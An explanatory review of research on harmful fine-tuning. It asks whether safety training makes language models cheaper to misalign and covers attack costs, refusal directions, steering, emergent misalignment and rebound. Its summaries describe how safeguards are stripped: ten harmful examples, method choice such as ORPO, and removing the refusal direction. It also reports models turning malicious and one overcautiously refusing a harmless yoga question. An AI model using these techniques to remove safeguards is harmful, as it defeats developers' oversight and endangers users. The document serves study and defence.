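# Why safety fine-tuning can make later harmful fine-tuning cheaper

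## What safety fine-tuning is, and what it costs to undo

Safety fine-tuning is further training that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful answers. Developers do it after the model has learned to write fluent text and before they release it. The result is called an aligned model. Customers, or anyone who has downloaded the model, can later train it further, and that training can counteract the safety fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning is any further training after which a model complies with harmful requests, whether or not anyone intended that effect.

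Since 2023, researchers have shown many times that harmful fine-tuning takes little data and little money. Some also argue that safety fine-tuning itself reduces how much of both is needed, because a model that has learned to tell acceptable answers from unacceptable ones already has most of what an attacker needs. This second claim is much harder to establish, partly because of how training works.

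### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its weights are the adjustable numbers inside that function, and they stay fixed until someone trains the model again. Even a small model today has billions of them. Its activations are the intermediate results the function computes for each input, so they change with every input.

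Training adjusts the model's weights in small steps, called gradient steps. In each step, a program runs the model on some examples and computes the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the desired output. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Finally, it changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

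The longest stage of training is usually pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, some of it dangerous, but it tends to continue a text rather than answer a question, and it does not consistently refuse harmful requests.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example answers. For a request $x$ and an example answer made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the loss is

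$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_{<i}$ for the part of the answer before token $i$. The loss falls as the model gives the example answer a higher probability. To teach refusal, a developer pairs harmful requests with polite refusals.

Preference training works from comparisons instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the language model trains to produce answers that earn a high predicted score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves, with the loss

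$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log(p_c / p_r) - \log(q_c / q_r)]\big).$$

Here $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the chosen and rejected answers, and $q_c$ and $q_r$ are the corresponding probabilities from a frozen copy of the model made before this stage. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a scale factor. The loss falls as the model's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one grows relative to the frozen copy's.

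Neither formula refers to safety. Whether the model learns to refuse or comply depends only on the examples, so the same methods teach a model to refuse and to stop refusing.

Fine-tuning methods that need fewer resources have also spread. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. LoRA adds to a $d \times k$ weight matrix $W$ the product of a $d \times r$ matrix and an $r \times k$ matrix, with $r$ much smaller than $d$ or $k$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. With $r = 8$, the two smaller matrices have 65,536 entries in total, or 0.4% as many. This reduction lets people with modest hardware fine-tune models for whatever purpose they choose.

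### What the reversal costs

Attack cost means the examples, training steps, computing power or money needed to bring a model to a stated level of harmfulness while keeping it capable. Published figures rarely cover all of this, and most give only the number of examples and a harmfulness score.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) published an early and much-cited set of figures in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They studied two models, both now long superseded: GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through a paid service without giving them the weights, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had published. They tested each model on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had GPT-4 grade every response from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of responses with the worst grade.

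Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than 20 US cents. The same number of examples raised Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate from 0.3% to 50.0% in five gradient steps. Fifty examples raised it to 80.3%, and a hundred raised it no further. The test instructions did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had become compliant with harmful requests in general rather than memorising a few bad answers.

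Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on ordinary, harmless instruction data. After one pass through a widely used general-purpose dataset, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for the Llama model. Fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the rates much more, but businesses routinely do this kind of customisation with ordinary data. The team suggested that the model may lose the effects of its earlier safety training, or that training for helpfulness may work against harmlessness.

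A later experiment helps a little in choosing between causes. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on harmless instruction data and found more harmful behaviour in every case. They then trained one of the models, a one-billion-parameter Llama, on its own answers to the same questions. This left it far less harmful than training on human-written answers did. Most of the increase in harmfulness therefore seems to come from content or format that was new to the model, and little from fine-tuning itself.

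Fraser and colleagues repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, which governs the chance elements of training. In the most extreme case, the same recipe produced a Llama model that fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. A gap of several points between two models trained once each may therefore be due to chance, which makes it hard to tell from single runs whether one starting point is slightly easier to attack than another.

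Newer models still take little effort to attack. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six fine-tuning methods, first for making four aligned open models unsafe and then for making them safe again. The models were Llama 3.1, Mistral, GLM-4 and Gemma 2, each with seven to nine billion parameters. Four of the methods were forms of supervised fine-tuning with small add-ons, including LoRA. The other two were DPO and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which adds a preference term to the ordinary imitation loss. The full training set held 390 harmful questions, 30 in each of 13 categories. The unsafety score is the share of 1,900 separate test questions that drew an unsafe answer, as judged by a majority vote of three models.

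Fine-tuning with LoRA on 13 examples, one per category, sharply raised the unsafety scores of Llama 3.1 and GLM-4. Mistral's score rose too, but the model had already answered more than half of the test questions unsafely, so there was less safety training to undo. No smaller set was tested, so fewer examples might also be enough. The table gives the unsafety scores before and after training on the full set, and the last column covers supervised fine-tuning of all the weights.

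| Model | Before | LoRA | DPO | ORPO | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

Anyone who had tried only LoRA would have concluded that Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 resists harmful fine-tuning, but ORPO took the same model to 0.80. An attacker can choose whichever method takes the least effort, so one method's failure is weak evidence of safety. It is unclear why Gemma 2 resisted the other methods. Zhang and colleagues suspect differences in safety data, which the developers do not publish.

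The attacks also lowered the models' average score on four standard ability tests. LoRA training reduced it from 74.7 to 68.5, partly because Llama 3.1 stopped following the required answer format. ORPO reduced it only to 73.6.

ORPO was the most effective method for misaligning the models, but DPO generally restored the most safety when the team made them safe again (realignment), though the models lost some ability. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to the data. Harmful datasets pair a concrete harmful answer with a refusal that hardly varies, so imitating the answer works well. Safety datasets pair two answers, one only somewhat better than the other, so a method that learns the comparison generalises better than one that copies the wording. When the team alternated misalignment and realignment on Llama 3.1 for five rounds, both became less effective, with the misaligned versions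 growing less unsafe from round to round and the realigned versions less safe.

This asymmetry does not prove that breaking a model takes fewer examples than repairing it. Realignment used 500 or 950 examples, but nobody looked for the smallest number that would have worked. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that one safety example fully restored the safety of fine-tuned models, however many harmful examples they had been trained on. The result held across five models, with no loss of ability. If it holds widely, repairing a model can take as few examples as breaking it, at least if the model has previously had safety fine-tuning.

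Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic of these measurements in *TamperBench*. They attacked 21 open models in nine ways, running a search of 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. From each search they kept the most harmful version that had lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that cap, the most harmful version of one eight-billion-parameter model fell from 59% to 18% on that test. Harmfulness scores for such versions are misleading, because a model that damaged may comply with everything but be of little use to anyone.

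Under the cap, every model had at least one attack that took it above 0.74. This included five models that their developers had trained for tamper resistance, the degree to which safeguards survive changes to a model's weights or internal states. Larger models were not protected either. In a smaller set of trials, 64 harmful examples brought a 32-billion-parameter model to 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter one to 0.93. However, each of those two figures came from a search of 30 trials, so the number of examples understates the work for an attacker without a known recipe, who would have to run the failed trials too.

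Other measurements also indicate that safety fine-tuning takes little training to undo. Researchers at Microsoft found in 2026 that a very small training signal weakened safety behaviour across 15 open models. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) describes a defence that includes a deliberately unsafe model, made by fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter model on 2,500 harmful examples. The fine-tuning took 62 seconds on four H200 data-centre chips.

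### Four meanings of "cheaper"

The statement that safety fine-tuning is "cheap" to undo can mean at least four different things, which need different evidence. Let $C(M, h)$ be the attack cost of bringing model $M$ to harmfulness level $h$. Let $A$ be an aligned model and $B$ the same model without the safety fine-tuning.

1. Harmful fine-tuning is cheap outright: $C(A, h)$ is small, a few dozen examples or a few dollars.
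2. It is cheaper than the safety training it undoes: $C(A, h)$ is less than what the developer spent on making $A$ safe.
3. It is cheaper than the same harmful training would be without earlier safety training: $C(A, h) < C(B, h)$. This is the starting-point claim.
4. It yields more harm for the same effort: after equal amounts of harmful training, $A$ ends up more harmful than $B$.

The evidence that harmful fine-tuning takes few resources in absolute terms is among the strongest in this field, because it covers many models and several years and comes from teams that used different tests.

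The comparison with safety training also comes from Qi and colleagues, who contrasted the "thousands or millions of data points" used for safety tuning with the hundred or fewer in their attack. The difference is real, but the two datasets have different purposes. A developer's safety data has to cover every kind of harmful request and leave the model useful for everything else, while an attacker only needs the model to comply. *Safety at One Shot*, in which a single example repairs a model's safety, also suggests that developers use more safety data than they need.

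Neither finding is evidence for or against the starting-point claim. If ten examples undo the safety of an aligned model, that may be because safety fine-tuning made the harmful fine-tuning easier, or it may equally be because ten examples are enough to steer almost any capable model in almost any direction. Telling these apart requires a comparison with a model that has not had safety fine-tuning. Most of the experiments that people cite for the claim attack only an aligned model and report how much fine-tuning the attack took.

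A base model is an imperfect comparison for an aligned model because it follows instructions badly and so can look safer than it is. Hossain and colleagues measured harmfulness before any attack at 0.31 for the base version of Mistral 7B and 0.64 for the instruction-trained version, and they attribute the gap largely to the base model's poor grasp of instructions. A better comparison is a model with the same training in helpfulness but no training in refusal, though such a model may already comply with most harmful requests. If it starts at harm level $h$, its attack cost is zero, and no aligned model can have a lower cost. The starting-point claim is therefore meaningful only for levels of harm that both models start below, such as answers more detailed or more hostile than either would give unprompted.

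For a similar reason, either the claim about harm for equal effort or the starting-point claim can be true without the other. An aligned model starts out less harmful than the comparison model, so it may remain less harmful early in the attack but become more harmful later, and the result then depends on when harm is measured. The direct evidence is mixed. After equal searches for the worst attack, instruction-trained models mostly ended more harmful than their base versions in the Llama 3 family and less harmful in the Qwen3 family. Instruction training also includes much besides safety, so even a consistent result would not have shown that safety training was the cause. Experiments on rebound, the fast loss of a trained behaviour when a model then trains on opposite data, come closer to the comparison that the starting-point claim requires.

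Researchers have offered four explanations for why safety fine-tuning is so easy to undo. The contrast explanation is that safety fine-tuning sharpens the model's internal separation between acceptable and unacceptable responses, so an attacker only has to reverse which kind the model tends to produce. The reversion explanation is that a model still tends to return to what it learned in its much longer pre-training, and harmful fine-tuning moves it in that direction. The shallowness explanation is that safety fine-tuning changes too little in the model for the effect to survive further training. The entanglement explanation is that safety depends on weights and activations that also serve the model's other abilities, so almost any later training disturbs it. The contrast explanation leads most directly to the starting-point claim, because the attacker makes use of the separation that safety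 fine-tuning produced.

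## The view that safety training builds a contrast an attacker can reverse

West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, argue that the better developers align a model with one set of values, the easier they may make it for someone else to turn the model towards the opposite set. A model needs some way of telling bad answers from good ones to avoid the bad ones reliably, and developers often define good behaviour as the absence of bad, as in "harmless". Safety training therefore teaches the model to draw that distinction more sharply. If the training also isolates the distinction from everything else that varies between answers, such as topic, style and skill, someone could reverse the model's preference between good and bad without changing the rest of its behaviour. West and Aydin call this "sign-inversion".

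Isolating the contrast from the model's other abilities matters as much as making it sharp, because an attacker has little use for a damaged model. If harmlessness relied on the same machinery as fluency and reasoning, nobody could attack it without damaging them too. A developer who trains a model to refuse only harmful requests, and to stay as useful as before for everything else, has already separated harmlessness from those abilities for the attacker.

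West and Aydin illustrate this with geometry. They treat a model's activations for a prompt, its internal state, as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In their sketch of a strongly aligned model, the states that lead to unacceptable answers form a cluster well away from the others, and one constant shift leads from an ordinary state to an unacceptable one:

$$v^+(x) \approx v(x) + c.$$

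Here $v(x)$ is the model's state for prompt $x$ just before it answers, $v^+(x)$ is the state that leads to the unacceptable answer, and $c$ is a "steering vector" that is the same for every prompt. Adding such a vector while the model runs is called activation steering. In a weakly aligned model the clusters overlap, so the same shift may not change the answer.

West and Aydin describe their piece as an opinion article, and the clusters in it are an illustration, not plotted data. Their worked example uses steering to shift a model's answers about Vladimir Putin from neutral to favourable. They mention fine-tuning only briefly, as another way to tamper with a model.

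Steering does not change a model's weights, but fine-tuning does, so the argument needs another step before it can explain how much fine-tuning an attack needs. One plausible step is that if a single clean contrast controls whether the model complies, training examples about fraud, weapons and hate speech all produce gradients that point in roughly the same direction, so a handful of examples is enough. If the contrast is blurred, the gradients partly cancel and the attacker needs more examples. This would explain why fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples made it comply with harmful requests that were not among them. But it supports the starting-point claim only if safety fine-tuning, rather than an earlier stage of training, made the contrast clean.

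### A theorem about prompts

The paradox has a mathematical relative. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat the probabilities that a model gives to sentences as a mixture of two parts:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+.$$

$P_-$ produces badly behaved sentences and $P_+$ well-behaved ones. The weight $\alpha$ is the share of $P_-$ in the model before it has read any prompt, and alignment training aims to make $\alpha$ small. The distinguishability $\beta$ measures how much $P_-$ and $P_+$ differ. After any run of sentences drawn from $P_-$, the next sentence drawn from $P_-$ has a log ratio of its probability under $P_-$ to its probability under $P_+$ that is on average greater than $\beta$.

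A prompt shifts the mixture in the way that evidence shifts a probability under Bayes' rule. The odds of the harmful part start at $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, which is close to $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is small. Each badly behaved sentence in the prompt multiplies them by a factor of about $e^{\beta}$ or more, so the two parts draw level after roughly

$$n \approx \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\beta}$$

sentences. Past this tipping point the model behaves mostly like its harmful part. The theorem itself guarantees success at a somewhat greater length,

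$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets how closely the model's behaviour has to approach that of the harmful part.

An attacker needs a longer prompt when harmful behaviour is rarer (a smaller $\alpha$) and a shorter one when it is more distinct (a larger $\beta$). The paradox arises if alignment training makes harmful behaviour both rarer and more distinct, and the second change has the larger effect. Some invented values show that the required prompt can end up either longer or shorter.

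| | α | β | Tipping point (sentences) | Full formula, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 0.1 | 0.1 | 23 | 60 |
| After, with much sharper contrast | 0.001 | 0.5 | 14 | 21 |
| After, with slightly sharper contrast | 0.001 | 0.2 | 35 | 53 |

Cutting $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.001 triples $\log(1/\alpha)$, so $\beta$ has to more than triple before the tipping point comes sooner. The full formula is less favourable to the developer because it has extra terms that shrink as $\beta$ grows and do not depend on $\alpha$. Under that formula, doubling $\beta$ shortens the prompt from 60 sentences to 53 even with the same cut in $\alpha$, and it shortens the prompt for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.4. Both columns are rough guides, because the theorem gives a sufficient length and a shorter prompt might also work.

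Wolf and colleagues estimated these quantities for Llama 2 13B. To represent the harmful part, they fine-tuned a copy of the model to express an undesirable attitude. For the aligned chat version, the estimated tipping point was about three sentences, close to where the model's behaviour actually changed. The base version's $\beta$ was about one fifth as large, which fits the idea that preference training sharpens the contrast. Yet the base model gave undesirable answers after one sentence of prompting, when the chat model still gave none, so the chat model's smaller $\alpha$ seems to have outweighed its larger $\beta$.

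That comparison, between an aligned model and its own base version, goes against the paradox. It is only suggestive, because the two versions received prompts in different formats and the attitudes tested were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, not willingness to help with dangerous requests. Wolf and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that RLHF raises $\beta$ and so makes undesired behaviour easier to reach. Their theorem also assumes fixed weights, so it covers what a prompt can bring out of a model but not the effect of training on harmful examples.

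Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Emulated Disalignment*, reversed safety training by means other than a prompt. They found that safer models generally became more harmful once reversed, except at the strongest alignment settings. This result bears more on how much harm an attacker can do with the same effort than on how much effort an attack takes.

### One refusal direction, or several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence for the geometric picture in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found a refusal direction in each, meaning a direction in the model's activations that strongly influences whether it refuses. Removing that direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined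 to list the health benefits of yoga because, it said, yoga could be dangerous.

Removing the direction hardly changed the models' other abilities. In the largest model of each family, the score on MMLU, a test of knowledge across 57 subjects, moved by at most 1.4 percentage points. Scores on a truthfulness test fell more consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points, possibly because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at less than $5. West and Aydin, who cite this work, have this kind of isolation in mind.

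Arditi and colleagues disabled the contrast rather than reversing it. A model with a reversed preference would help with harmful requests and refuse harmless ones, which few attackers would want. Most want a model that answers everything, so disabling the contrast is enough. This weakens the link to the starting-point claim, because a model that never learned to refuse has no contrast to disable. The study also does not settle where the direction came from. All 13 models had been through safety fine-tuning, and the researchers leave open whether the direction represents refusal or something like "harm" or "danger".

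Later work has found a more complex structure than a single direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two of the results. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions, any of which can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so an attack may suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a defence based on this distinction, reports that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and that the general structure appears in five model families.

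*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in three chat models. Some concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crime, and others covered questions that lack necessary information or ask for something the model cannot do. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, for instance whether it cited a policy or asked for missing details.

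Removing the safety direction was more selective. Most safety refusals disappeared, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in several categories unrelated to safety. Refusal thus has more internal structure than one switch, but the extra structure gives developers little protection, because the refusals that an attacker wants to be rid of still depend largely on one direction. (Some researchers dispute that safety has any distinct region of its own inside a model.)

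### Base models already tell harmful from harmless

Researchers can check whether safety fine-tuning creates the separation by looking for it in base models. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, trained simple classifiers to tell malicious questions from ordinary ones using only a model's activations. They tested base and aligned versions of models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. After the first few layers, the classifiers were right more than 95% of the time, and they did about as well on base models as on aligned ones.

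The malicious questions came from existing safety tests, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the ordinary ones, so the classifiers may have detected differences in style as well as harmfulness. But other measurements support the same conclusion. Wolf and colleagues ran a similar test on the activations of base LLaMA models, using statements that expressed desirable and undesirable versions of 100 behaviours, and average accuracy was about 95% at both model sizes. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) found a clean separation of harmful from harmless prompts in four Qwen3 base models, before any alignment training.

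The base models lacked a connection between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. Zhou, Yu and colleagues converted middle-layer activations into the tokens they made most likely. In aligned models, malicious questions led to tokens with a negative tone, which later layers turned into the opening words of a refusal. Base models did not show this pattern. The team concluded that models learn ethical concepts in pre-training and that alignment attaches a response to them. Across seven aligned models, those with a more consistent pattern tended to comply with fewer malicious requests (a correlation of −0.52), though the sample is too small to establish much.

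This removes much of the support that the contrast explanation gives to the starting-point claim. If pre-training supplies the separation, an attacker who starts from a base model has it too, and has no refusals to undo. Safety fine-tuning might still widen the separation. A classifier that is right 95% of the time shows that two groups of activations can be distinguished, but not how far apart they are or how much the difference affects the output. Wolf and colleagues' estimate of $\beta$ was five times larger for the chat model, which suggests such widening, at least in output probabilities. In addition, most of these classifiers sorted requests, whereas the contrast explanation is about responses.

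A narrower version of the view fits the evidence better. Safety fine-tuning makes much of the model's behaviour depend on a distinction already present in the model, which leaves an attacker little to change. Reversing the safety training would therefore take little fine-tuning. But this gives no reason to expect that a model that never learned to refuse would need more fine-tuning to reach the same harmful behaviour.

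### Persona features

Studies of emergent misalignment suggest that harmful fine-tuning can also draw on material from pre-training. Betley and colleagues discovered the phenomenon in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice, and steered the model with the features whose activation had increased most.

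From 2.1 million features, the researchers picked the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The most powerful, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active on the speech of morally questionable characters in text like that used for pre-training. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Several of the others relate to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

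Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many kinds of character from its pre-training text. Fine-tuning the model on bad advice about car maintenance, for example, then strengthens the characters who would give such advice, and these characters behave badly in other matters too. If so, harmful fine-tuning partly exploits characters the model learned before any safety training.

OpenAI also tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which it had trained to answer every query, without any examples of refusal. This version and the ordinary one became misaligned to a similar degree when fine-tuned on the same bad advice. When the team instead trained versions of OpenAI's o3-mini with reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, the helpful-only versions became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained ones. If safety training made the same harmful fine-tuning more effective,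 the safety-trained models should have become more misaligned than the helpful-only ones, but they did not in either case.

The comparison has three limitations. The supervised runs used about 6,000 examples each, so they do not show whether the two versions would have differed after training on far fewer. The tests measured malicious or unethical answers to 44 questions, not compliance with dangerous requests. And 7% of the helpful-only GPT-4o's answers already counted as misaligned before fine-tuning, because of a few narrow faults such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user.

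*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features related to refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Only a fifth of the features the team selected as promising induced any misalignment, but randomly chosen features almost never did.

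Harmful fine-tuning therefore seems to weaken the refusal that safety training had strengthened in these models, and also to strengthen villainous characters that the models probably learned in pre-training. The contrast explanation accounts for the weakened refusal, but the characters would be equally available to someone who started from a base model. They may emerge only if the fine-tuning data has the right format, though. Vetter and colleagues retrieved the web documents that most activated the harmful features, many of them stories of villains and domination. They found that fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but that fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs a language model had generated from the same content did.

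### What a clean separation offers defenders

Developers can use a clean separation as well. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this by deliberately adding toxic text to pre-training. They suspected that a model with little experience of toxic language represents toxicity in directions that overlap with those of unrelated concepts, so that suppressing it damages other abilities. For a feature with direction $v_i$ of length 1, they define its entanglement as

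$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

the largest overlap with any other feature. In a toy model, entanglement fell sharply as training included more data about a rare feature.

The team then trained a series of one-billion-parameter Olmo models on a constant amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum with little moderation and much abuse. Simple classifiers detected toxicity slightly better from the activations of a model trained with 4chan text than from those of one trained without it. The more important test measured how well steering could suppress toxic output. The table gives toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 and the loss on ordinary text, where higher means more damage to the model's general ability.

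| Pre-training text | Steering | Toxicity | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| Clean only | Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 3.23 |

The model trained on toxic data was more toxic than the clean model before steering but less toxic after it. Even weak steering made it less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, and did less damage. After preference training with DPO, toxicity was 27.5 for the model with 10% toxic data and 38.9 for the clean one. The difference was much smaller after supervised fine-tuning (37.6 against 39.3). Raising the share of toxic data above 10% made the steered models more toxic again.

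These models were small, and toxic language is only one kind of harm. The separation also came from pre-training data rather than safety training, so the experiment shows what developers can do with a clean contrast, whatever its origin. Li and colleagues did not steer the models towards toxicity or fine-tune them on harmful answers, so their results don't show whether an attacker would have gained as much as the defender did. However, the geometry gives no reason to think only one side would benefit.

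Monitoring is another use. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature alone distinguished every misaligned model from every aligned one. Its activation rose substantially when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while tests of the model's answers still found no misalignment. A company that sells fine-tuning could check this feature before a customer's model goes into use. Zhou, Yu and colleagues found that their classifiers could also recognise jailbreak prompts from the early layers, so a monitor may be able to catch some attacks that get past a model's refusals.

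Repair can also be quick. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1% by fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code. A similarly short run on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5%, though that model remained more likely to write insecure code. The small amount of data needed to reverse a contrast can therefore help whoever trains the model last. A developer who hosts a model can monitor, steer and retrain it after a customer has finished, but can't do so with a copy that someone has downloaded.

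## The view that models revert towards their earlier training

The reversion explanation starts from the fact that pre-training can use trillions of tokens, while safety fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call a model's tendency to return to its pre-trained behaviour "elasticity". They divide it into resistance, a pre-trained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour during alignment training, and rebound, a return to that behaviour.

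### Training as compression

Ji and colleagues derive elasticity from the fact that a model that predicts text well can also compress it. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, stores a token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The total number of bits for an answer is the supervised fine-tuning loss in different units, so lowering the loss on a dataset means compressing that dataset better. Ji and colleagues treat a model trained in several stages as one compressor shared by several datasets.

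The theory represents each dataset as a tree in which every branch adds a token and every complete answer has a probability. A model of limited size captures only the top layers of the tree. When datasets $D_1, D_2, \dots$ share a model, the probability at each point of the tree is an average in which larger datasets count for more:

$$p^{D} = \frac{\sum_i |D_i|\, p^{D_i}}{\sum_i |D_i|}.$$

Let $D_1$ be the pre-training data, $D_2$ the alignment data and $D_3$ the data from some later fine-tuning. The ratio $k = |D_1|/|D_2|$ is very large, and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$ is very small. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how well the model compresses $D_1$ and $D_2$, the elasticity theorem states that

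$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means that the two sides stay within a constant factor of each other. As the later fine-tuning data grows, the model's fit to the alignment data changes about $k$ times as fast as its fit to the pre-training data. If the pre-training data were 10,000 times larger, the alignment data would feel the disturbance roughly 10,000 times as strongly.

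Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series. The same force $F$ acts on both, so $F = s_1 x_1 = s_2 x_2$, and the spring with the greater stiffness $s$ has the smaller stretch $x$. Stiffness corresponds to dataset size, and stretch corresponds to a change in KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probability distribution is from the dataset's.

The theorem makes the simplifying assumption that the probabilities of answers follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few answers are very common and most are rare, with the same parameters for every dataset. Ji and colleagues name this assumption as the main theoretical weakness. They also treat the datasets as statistically independent and have the model train on all of them together, so the order of training has no effect.

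Ji and colleagues also use $\gamma$ inconsistently. They define it as a constant minus the ratio of compressed to original length, so a higher value means better compression, but their text treats a higher value as worse. Taken literally, the theorem implies that the model compresses both datasets better as the fine-tuning data grows. Ji and colleagues clearly mean the opposite, but the evidence that alignment gets worse has to come from experiments.

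Even with its sign corrected, the theorem compares two datasets within one model, not two models as the starting-point claim does. If anything, the spring analogy suggests that more safety data would help, because a stiffer spring stretches less. Yet in their rebound experiments, Ji and colleagues found that models with more safety training lost it faster. They attributed this to the greater distance between such a model and its pre-trained state.

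### The resistance test

To test whether models resist alignment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three base models, two from the Llama 2 family and one from Llama 3, on three datasets covering general instructions, truthfulness and safety. They divided each dataset into three equal parts and saved a copy of the model after training on each part. They collected each copy's answers to new prompts and trained the copies on one another's answers. Forward training moves an earlier copy towards a later one, and inverse training moves a later copy back. If models resist alignment, inverse training should have a lower loss than forward training.

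Inverse training gave the lower figure in all 27 comparisons, though the margins varied widely. The largest gap was 0.2268 for inverse training against 0.3229 for forward training, with Llama 3 on general instructions. The smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721, with the smaller Llama 2 model on truthfulness. On the safety data, six of the nine gaps were below 0.01. Ji and colleagues give one figure per comparison without error bars, so the smallest gaps could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why all 27 results point the same way.

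More seriously, the two directions use different text, and loss depends partly on how predictable the target text is. If the early copies wrote more predictable answers than the late ones, inverse training would have the lower loss even if models had no tendency to revert. The test also starts and ends with partly fine-tuned models, so it does not show how easily any of them would return to the base model.

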